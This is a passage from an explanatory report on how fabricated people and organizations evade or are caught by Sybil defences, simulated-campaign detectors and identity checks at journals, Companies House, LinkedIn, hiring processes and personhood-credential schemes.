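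The agents were also easily influenced. When ordinary agents could see campaign posts, between 10 and 15 of them restated the story in their own posts, and the detector then flagged many of their channels. Real people who repeat a rumour could also be mistaken for members of the operation, but a simulation with such agreeable agents can't show how many people this would affect.

This sameness is common in such simulations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models tend to play an "average persona" and vary less than real people do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 simulations and finds that 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether the output looked believable. Each post from a simulated crowd can look believable even if the crowd is far too uniform, and a detector of unlikely agreement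 depends on how uniform the group is.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that has run with up to 100,000 agents. Several of the *Science* article's writers also worked on it. The simulator records which simulated user saw which post and what changed afterwards, so it can be useful for comparing campaign designs. A language model judges the effect of each post, and the researchers say that even at this scale the simulator does not estimate persuasion in the real world.

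Simulated operators can cause the opposite error and make detectors look too good. Those in the Southern California experiment had no reason to hide, and the Telegram campaigns did not change tactics when a detector found them. The Telegram channels also had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use old accounts. Planting fakes in real data is the better of the two designs because the rest of the data is real, but it still tests detectors against operators who don't adapt.

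Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that as more genuine users write with language models, real posts may become more alike, making campaigns harder to detect. If that happens, their simulation, though a poor copy of Telegram in 2025, would be a better guide to what detectors will face later.

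## Identity checks on people and companies

If genuine posts become as similar to one another as those of a simulated crowd, a site can still check whether a separate person is behind each account. Identity verification means checking that a person or company is who it claims to be, through documents, an institutional login, a registry or a meeting. Better language models don't directly weaken these checks, because nobody is judging the writing, but the checks are only as reliable as whoever carries them out.

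### Why somebody has to vouch

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack in which one party gains influence by posing as many separate members. He studied computer networks whose members know one another only through messages. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

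The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are two is to do something that one of them couldn't do alone. A network can, for example, give every member a puzzle that takes a whole computer's effort to solve in time. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest genuine member can pose as ρ members.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can pass them one after another under new names, without limit.
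- If the network admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q attackers can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If genuine members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can pose as one member for every q genuine ones. With 1,000 genuine members and ten vouchers required, that allows 100 identities.

These limits also apply to people, though less exactly. If a client interviews a consultancy's fifteen staff one at a time, one person with a voice changer can play all of them. Putting all fifteen on one call used to require fifteen people. AI agents that speak and appear on video remove that requirement, so the number of personas depends on the operator's computing budget, much as it depends on ρ in the proof.

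Douceur also listed the conditions a network would have to meet to work without an authority. All members would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers would have to exceed the number of bad members. He judged that no large system could meet these conditions.

An authority can prevent one person from posing as many only if it gives each person exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a journal that trusts university email addresses relies on each university's IT office to issue them carefully and close old ones.

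### Links that fakes can't easily get

Some researchers have tried to replace the authority that checks identities with the links that real people make, such as friendships on a social network. An operator can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but a link to a real person needs that person's consent. There should therefore be few links between the real accounts and the fake ones, and SybilGuard (2006) and SybilInfer (2009) both look for this pattern.

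Both rely on three assumptions, according to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015). There must be few links between fake and real members. The real members' network must be "fast-mixing", meaning that someone who keeps following random links could soon be almost anywhere in it. The defender must know at least one real member to start from.

Suppose a network has 10,000 real members with 50 links each, or 500,000 in all, counting links between two real members twice. If 100 of those links lead to fake members, a walk that starts at a real member and follows random links has a 0.02% chance of reaching a fake at each step, or about 0.2% in ten steps. These chances are the same whether the operator has 100 fakes behind those links or a million. But if every real member accepts two fake contacts among their 50 links, the chance rises to 4% per step and about 34% in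 ten steps.

Real people accept contacts from fake accounts. *SybilFrame* (2015) cites a study of Renren, a large Chinese social network, which found that links there did not reflect strong trust. On Twitter, most links to fake accounts came from a small group of users who followed back anyone who followed them, and ordinary users also followed strangers back out of courtesy.

Real networks also consist of many communities, so a small genuine group with few outside contacts can look like a cluster of fakes. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) reports that these defences are sensitive to community structure, and that many social networks failed tests of the fast-mixing assumption.

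A paper mill can gain links to real people by selling authorship. Most of the listed authors on papers from the mill Tanu.pro appear to have been real customers, so a defence that looks for groups with few co-authorship links to genuine researchers would have found thousands of links. A fabricated consultancy with a few paying clients could gain links the same way. Trust networks are therefore more useful against mass-produced accounts than against a fake organization that does business with real people.

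### Journals

Journals could rely on universities to confirm researchers' identities, but STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* notes that they often ask only for a working email address. STM followed that report in March 2025 with a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework. Under the draft, a journal would assess its risk of identity fraud, offer researchers several ways to verify their identity, and decide how to proceed based on how much trust the result justifies.

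STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends using existing systems, such as university logins and trust markers in ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent ID numbers. Anyone can open an ORCID record, but an institution adds the trust marker, for example to confirm that it employs the researcher.

Few journals have acted on this. In April 2026 Tim Lloyd, a member of the STM group that wrote the framework, said in The Scholarly Kitchen that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. He blames the variety of researchers' circumstances, a few large software suppliers that are slow to change, and overworked editors who already have tools for checking content. Lloyd runs a company that sells identity services, so he gains if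 publishers buy more, but a member of the group otherwise has little reason to understate its progress.

With so little uptake, the best available test of Lloyd's suggested checks is how they would have done in the known cases. He suggests that platforms send a one-time code to each user's email address. This would stop people from registering an institutional address they don't control, but the operator of SAGE's review ring controlled the Gmail accounts and would have received the codes. Confirming affiliations would have stopped all 26 of Kersjes's personas. Checking publication history would have been less useful, because half of them had publications.

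If a paper mill pays €100 for each verified identity, uses it for five reviews and needs two reviewers per paper, the identities add €40 to the cost of each paper. Most mills could absorb that at the prices they charge for authorship, although Lloyd expects even small extra costs to make mills unprofitable. Identity checks would probably hurt mills more by giving universities a named person to question.

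### Directors on the UK register

Companies House, the UK's company register, used to accept almost anything people sent it. Tax Policy Associates' *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) shows an entry for a company secretary called Adolf Tooth Fairy Hitler. The law required the registrar to register any company whose paperwork was complete.

In 2013 Kevin Brewer, who ran a company-formation business, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, to show that nobody checked the details. Companies House accepted this filing and later ones naming other politicians and an invented person. In 2018 a court ordered Brewer to pay about £12,000 for submitting false information.

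A much larger test covered agents who set up companies for others. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of them in 182 countries, asking for untraceable companies. In 48% of the replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in the United States and Britain. The researchers stopped before buying, so some agents might have asked for documents later.

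Since 18 November 2025, nobody can set up a UK company until its directors have verified their identities. People with significant control, who own or control a company, must verify within 14 days of its creation. Existing directors had to verify when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement. They can use a free government login or an authorised agent, such as an accountant, solicitor or formation agent. Agents may charge (Companies House, 2025).

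A year later, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reported more than 12 million verified appointments and over 75,000 corrections to personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reported that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements by 11 November 2026, and 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. Roughly 650,000 of the register's 5.5 million or so companies had not yet complied.

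None of these figures shows how many invented directors the checks turned away. Most directors are presumably honest, so compliance would probably be high even if the checks stopped nobody. The companies that have not complied probably include dormant firms and firms whose owners forgot, as well as fakes.

The checks may help more with linking companies that share a director. Companies House expects to connect several directorships to one person, which was difficult when an operator could enter a new name for each company. Someone who wants to run ten fabricated firms must now put one verified name on all ten, find other people to be directors, or use stolen identities that pass the check.

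Enforcement has been mild so far. Three directors received the first convictions in September 2026, with fines of £80 to £307, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Two had verified late, and the third had let a colleague act unverified. All three were real people who would have passed the check, so we can learn little from their cases about how the system handles fakes.

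Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) says fines reach only £2,000 in the worst cases. It also lists gaps in the identity checks, including limited partnerships and companies that serve as directors of other companies. Most company secretaries and others who file documents won't have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to PKF Francis Clark (2026).

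### Agents, addresses and hired directors

Formation agents are another weakness. The National Crime Agency describes one that registered between 4,000 and 5,000 businesses at a single London address. In June 2026 the High Court closed two other agents, UK Sinosia Business and Longshine Overseas, which had registered over 4,300 companies, mostly for clients in China. There was no evidence that they had carried out money-laundering checks.

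The Insolvency Service also found that the two agents were not really separate. Their listed director admitted that they were essentially one company, and a man not named on the register appeared to control both until November 2024. He denied all knowledge of them, but he held the lease on their address and had signed a rental agreement with one of them. Both agents dated from before the new checks, so the case does not show that those checks failed.

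A director who passes the identity check can still give a false address. Tax Policy Associates predicted this in 2023, citing a Cardiff flat whose owner had received tax bills for 11,000 Chinese firms. It suggested posting a code to each new company's address and refusing registration until someone entered the code. Companies House has gained powers since then. Spotlight on Corruption reports that since March 2024 it has removed 145,000 registered office addresses that it suspected companies were using without consent. It can remove an address only after the company is on the register.

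The director may also be a real person paid to stand in. Tax Policy Associates calls these people "muppet directors" and reproduces a Facebook post offering £450 a time to anyone with a passport or driving licence and proof of address. They pass a properly run identity check because their documents and faces are genuine. Tax Policy Associates says it isn't clear how a registry could stop this, and suggests warning new directors that they may be taking part in a crime.

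### Ownership reports and signed roles

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act required most companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, but an interim rule exempted US companies in March 2025. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they need not report American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

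The reports would have been of limited use for detecting fabricated firms, because the public could not search the database and FinCEN largely took the reports on trust. But they included a copy of an identity document for each owner, which would have given investigators a lead and made a false report riskier. The Treasury presents the change as relief for millions of small business owners, nearly all of whom were presumably honest.

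A newer scheme is meant to verify a company, a person and that person's job together. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a code that identifies a legal entity in financial transactions. GLEIF's *Organizational Identity LEI & vLEI* describes the verifiable version, the vLEI, as a cryptographic credential that combines the entity's LEI with an individual's identity and official role. A finance director could use it to sign a contract, and the recipient's software could check the signature.

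According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, a company first obtains a credential for itself from an approved issuer, then credentials for people in official roles. The issuer must check each person's identity. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports on a trial with the Bank for International Settlements and describes each signature as evidence that the signer held a verified position when signing.

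An invented finance director could not get this credential without a real person to present to the issuer. But the company chooses whom to present, so the owner of a fabricated consultancy could nominate a relative. The owner could also get one credential and list fourteen invented colleagues on the website without any. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) provides for companies with a sole employee, which is reasonable because a one-person company can be genuine. The vLEI would help a client most if the client required one from everyone who writes to it or signs work done for it. But until many genuine firms have vLEIs, that requirement would exclude most of them.

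### LinkedIn and the list of real staff

In 2022 the 100-person consulting firm ISOutsource found more than 3,000 suspicious LinkedIn followers who claimed to work there. Many used the same photographs or text. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that LinkedIn at first told the firm that the profiles broke no rules. After a third complaint, LinkedIn asked for a spreadsheet of every legitimate employee with a link to each profile. The fake profiles soon disappeared.

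The list worked because the firm was real and knew its staff. But it would have been out of date as soon as the firm hired someone, and the firm's vice president didn't know how LinkedIn would treat new employees. The firm also had to give its complete staff list to LinkedIn, which had failed to keep out the fake profiles.

LinkedIn told KrebsOnSecurity that it stopped about 96% of the fake accounts it detected, a figure that excludes those it never detected. It was also considering verification by email domain. In 2023 it introduced several optional checks. Members can confirm their employer by entering a code sent to their work email address, and in some countries they can confirm their identity with a government document through an outside company.

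If LinkedIn had required the work email check, it would have stopped the 3,000 false claims about ISOutsource, because the operator had no mailboxes there. The check can't stop a fabricated firm, because the firm's operator owns its domain and can open fifteen mailboxes in a few minutes. If LinkedIn asked for a staff list, the operator would write that too. Employer confirmation protects real companies from impostors, but it gives no evidence that the employer is real.

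A missing badge is also weak evidence that a profile is fake when the checks are optional. Suppose 80% of genuine members have no identity badge. A missing badge then multiplies the odds that a profile is fake by at most 1.25. If none of a firm's fifteen staff has one, the multiplier could be as high as 28, because fifteen unrelated genuine members would all lack badges only about 3.5% of the time. But colleagues often ignore the same optional features, so the true multiplier would be much lower. Asking two or three of the staff to verify themselves would reveal more than counting badges.

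### Job applicants and paid experts

Employers often check a name thoroughly without checking that it belongs to the person in the interview. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) describes hiring an engineer for the news organisations The Markup and CalMatters. More than 400 applications arrived within 12 hours. Some applicants with different names shared phone numbers or email addresses, and many explained why they wanted the job in the same four-sentence pattern. Several listed a past employer, PixelFyre Code Labs, that seemed to exist only on LinkedIn.

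One applicant had a strong CV but several of these warning signs. Losowsky knew someone at a company on the CV, who confirmed the employment and highly recommended him. In the video interview, the man was evasive and said it felt freezing in Morrisville, North Carolina, where the temperature was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky sent a screenshot to the contact, who said this was not the person the company had hired.

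The reference truthfully described a real worker, but it misled Losowsky because somebody else was using that worker's name. The screenshot connected the name to a face. The same method would expose many impostors with little effort, although an operator could now use a generated copy of the real worker's face. Losowsky doesn't say whether the real worker knew about the application, so the identity could have been stolen or rented.

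He also cut suspicious applications to a few without checking anyone. After less than a day, he removed the advertisement from three job sites and found candidates through his own contacts. However, this gives people who don't know anyone at the organisation less chance of hearing about the job.

CBS News cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four job applicants will be fake by 2028. The same report describes a video that Dawid Moczadlo, a co-founder of a security company, posted online of his interview with an apparently AI-generated applicant. He asked the applicant to put a hand in front of his face, which can disrupt face-swapping software, and ended the interview when the applicant didn't.

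The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) gives some reason to think that asking users to respond to prompts during a video check worked against the face-swapping tools available until recently. Its researchers reviewed 17 such tools that criminals and others discussed online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a video check as if it came from a camera. The tools commonly lagged when a user had to respond to a prompt. But the researchers did not test the tools against identity checks and relied on the tools' own documentation. The review is also too old to describe today's software.

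Expert networks arrange paid calls between investors and people with specialist knowledge, so an impostor can sell false information directly. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* that investors now want to speak to almost anyone who knows about AI, and that the networks are adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

The evidence that identity checks work comes mainly from a company that sells them. Persona's *GLG seamlessly verifies experts globally for its insights network* claims a 90% reduction in incidents of suspicious activity at GLG, a large expert network that uses Persona's identity checks. The drop could mean that fewer impostors got in, or that those who did raised less suspicion. An identity check also can't show that a real person's answers come from experience rather than from a chatbot.

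### What a passed check leaves open

None of these checks confirms that a team exists. The table shows what passing each check does confirm and how a fabricated organization could still pass it.

| Check | What a pass confirms | How a fabricated organization could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an email address | Someone controls the mailbox | The operator runs the mailbox |
| University login or ORCID trust marker | A university recognises the account holder | Someone rents or steals a real researcher's login |
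| UK director check | The director matches an identity document | The owner is real and the staff are invented |
| vLEI role credential | A verified person holds a named role | Only the owner has a credential |
| LinkedIn work email | Someone has a mailbox at the company | The operator owns the company's domain |
| Identity document with a live face | The face matches the document | A hired stand-in or a face swap |

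Movchan Agency illustrates the most basic limit of identity checks. Its founder is a real person who could have passed every check on an owner, but those checks would not have covered the agency's 15 invented publicists. Checking the owner could even help the operator, because clients may take a verified director as a sign that the whole firm is genuine.

Checking every named person would close that gap but wouldn't stop an operator from renting identities. At the £450 in the Facebook post, fifteen identities would cost £6,750, well above the $500 that one security researcher estimated for a complete fake organization. Someone running a serious fraud could afford that, but the people who rent out their identities are potential witnesses. If each of the fifteen had a 5% chance of talking to an investigator, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would talk would be about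 54%. Fabricating an organization therefore remains possible with identity checks, but the operator has to either pay real people who may talk or steal identities whose owners may complain.

### Who bears the cost

Honest researchers without a university post have the most to lose from strict identity checks in publishing. Lloyd mentions independent scholars, early-career researchers with few publications, and people whose institutions don't belong to the shared login systems. He warns that careless verification could end up "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem". Many of these people work in poorer countries, and journals' screening tools may already flag them more often.

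STM's framework offers other ways to verify identity, but a paper mill can exploit each of them. If unaffiliated researchers can verify themselves with a letter from a colleague, a mill will supply letters. A journal can limit the harm by accepting these weaker checks only for submission and finding reviewers itself, using addresses it has confirmed independently. The only extra hurdle for an unaffiliated author would then be a slower search for reviewers.

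The main burden of identity checks on small firms is time. In a Companies House survey, 86% of customers called the UK process straightforward, though people who gave up before finishing may not have answered. One free check is a small burden for a sole director, but a company credential with issuance and maintenance fees is a larger one, especially for small firms, which have far fewer contracts over which to spread the fees.

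Whistleblowers, dissidents and people hiding from violent partners are among those who would be at risk if they had to give their names. A site that required real names might also have lost the pseudonymous Smut Clyde, who helped expose Kersjes's personas. Thieves also target stored identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

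### Proving personhood without a name

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a digital credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and nobody must be able to connect a holder's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer cooperate.

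In outline, it could work like this:

1. A government or another issuer checks a person once, for example at an office, and puts a credential on their phone that contains a secret number.
2. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid credential produced the pseudonym without revealing the secret.
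3. If the person tries to open a second account on that site, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site refuses. Another site would see an unrelated pseudonym.

A credential that gives each person one pseudonym per site supplies the authority that Douceur's result requires. An operator who wants fifteen accounts on a review site needs fifteen people's credentials, however good the operator's language models are. A whistleblower can post without giving a name to anyone, and the site doesn't have to store a passport photograph. Honest people who share an office address or write alike would no longer look like sockpuppets, because each would have a separate pseudonym.

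The one-account limit weakens if there are several issuers. Someone who can get a credential from each of five issuers can open five accounts on a site that accepts all five. A single issuer avoids this but has great power over who can take part online. It also has to recognise people who come back for a second credential, which may require biometric records. Collecting biometric data is contentious. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World, a company that scans people's irises to issue such a credential, to stop collecting scans in Spain during an investigation.

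Holders can also rent out their credentials, as hired directors rent out their names, and those who do may be harder to find because the system hides their identities. The same privacy would make it harder for investigators to link accounts across sites. A person may also let an AI agent run an account that holds a valid credential, so the credential doesn't prove that a human wrote anything.

These credentials suit reviews, comments and votes, where the number of independent people matters more than their names. They suit a consultancy less well, because a client needs to know whom to hold responsible for bad advice. If five institutes signed their reports on the same site with different credentials from a single issuer, a reader could infer that at least five people had taken part or rented out their credentials, but couldn't tell whether one person had written all five reports.
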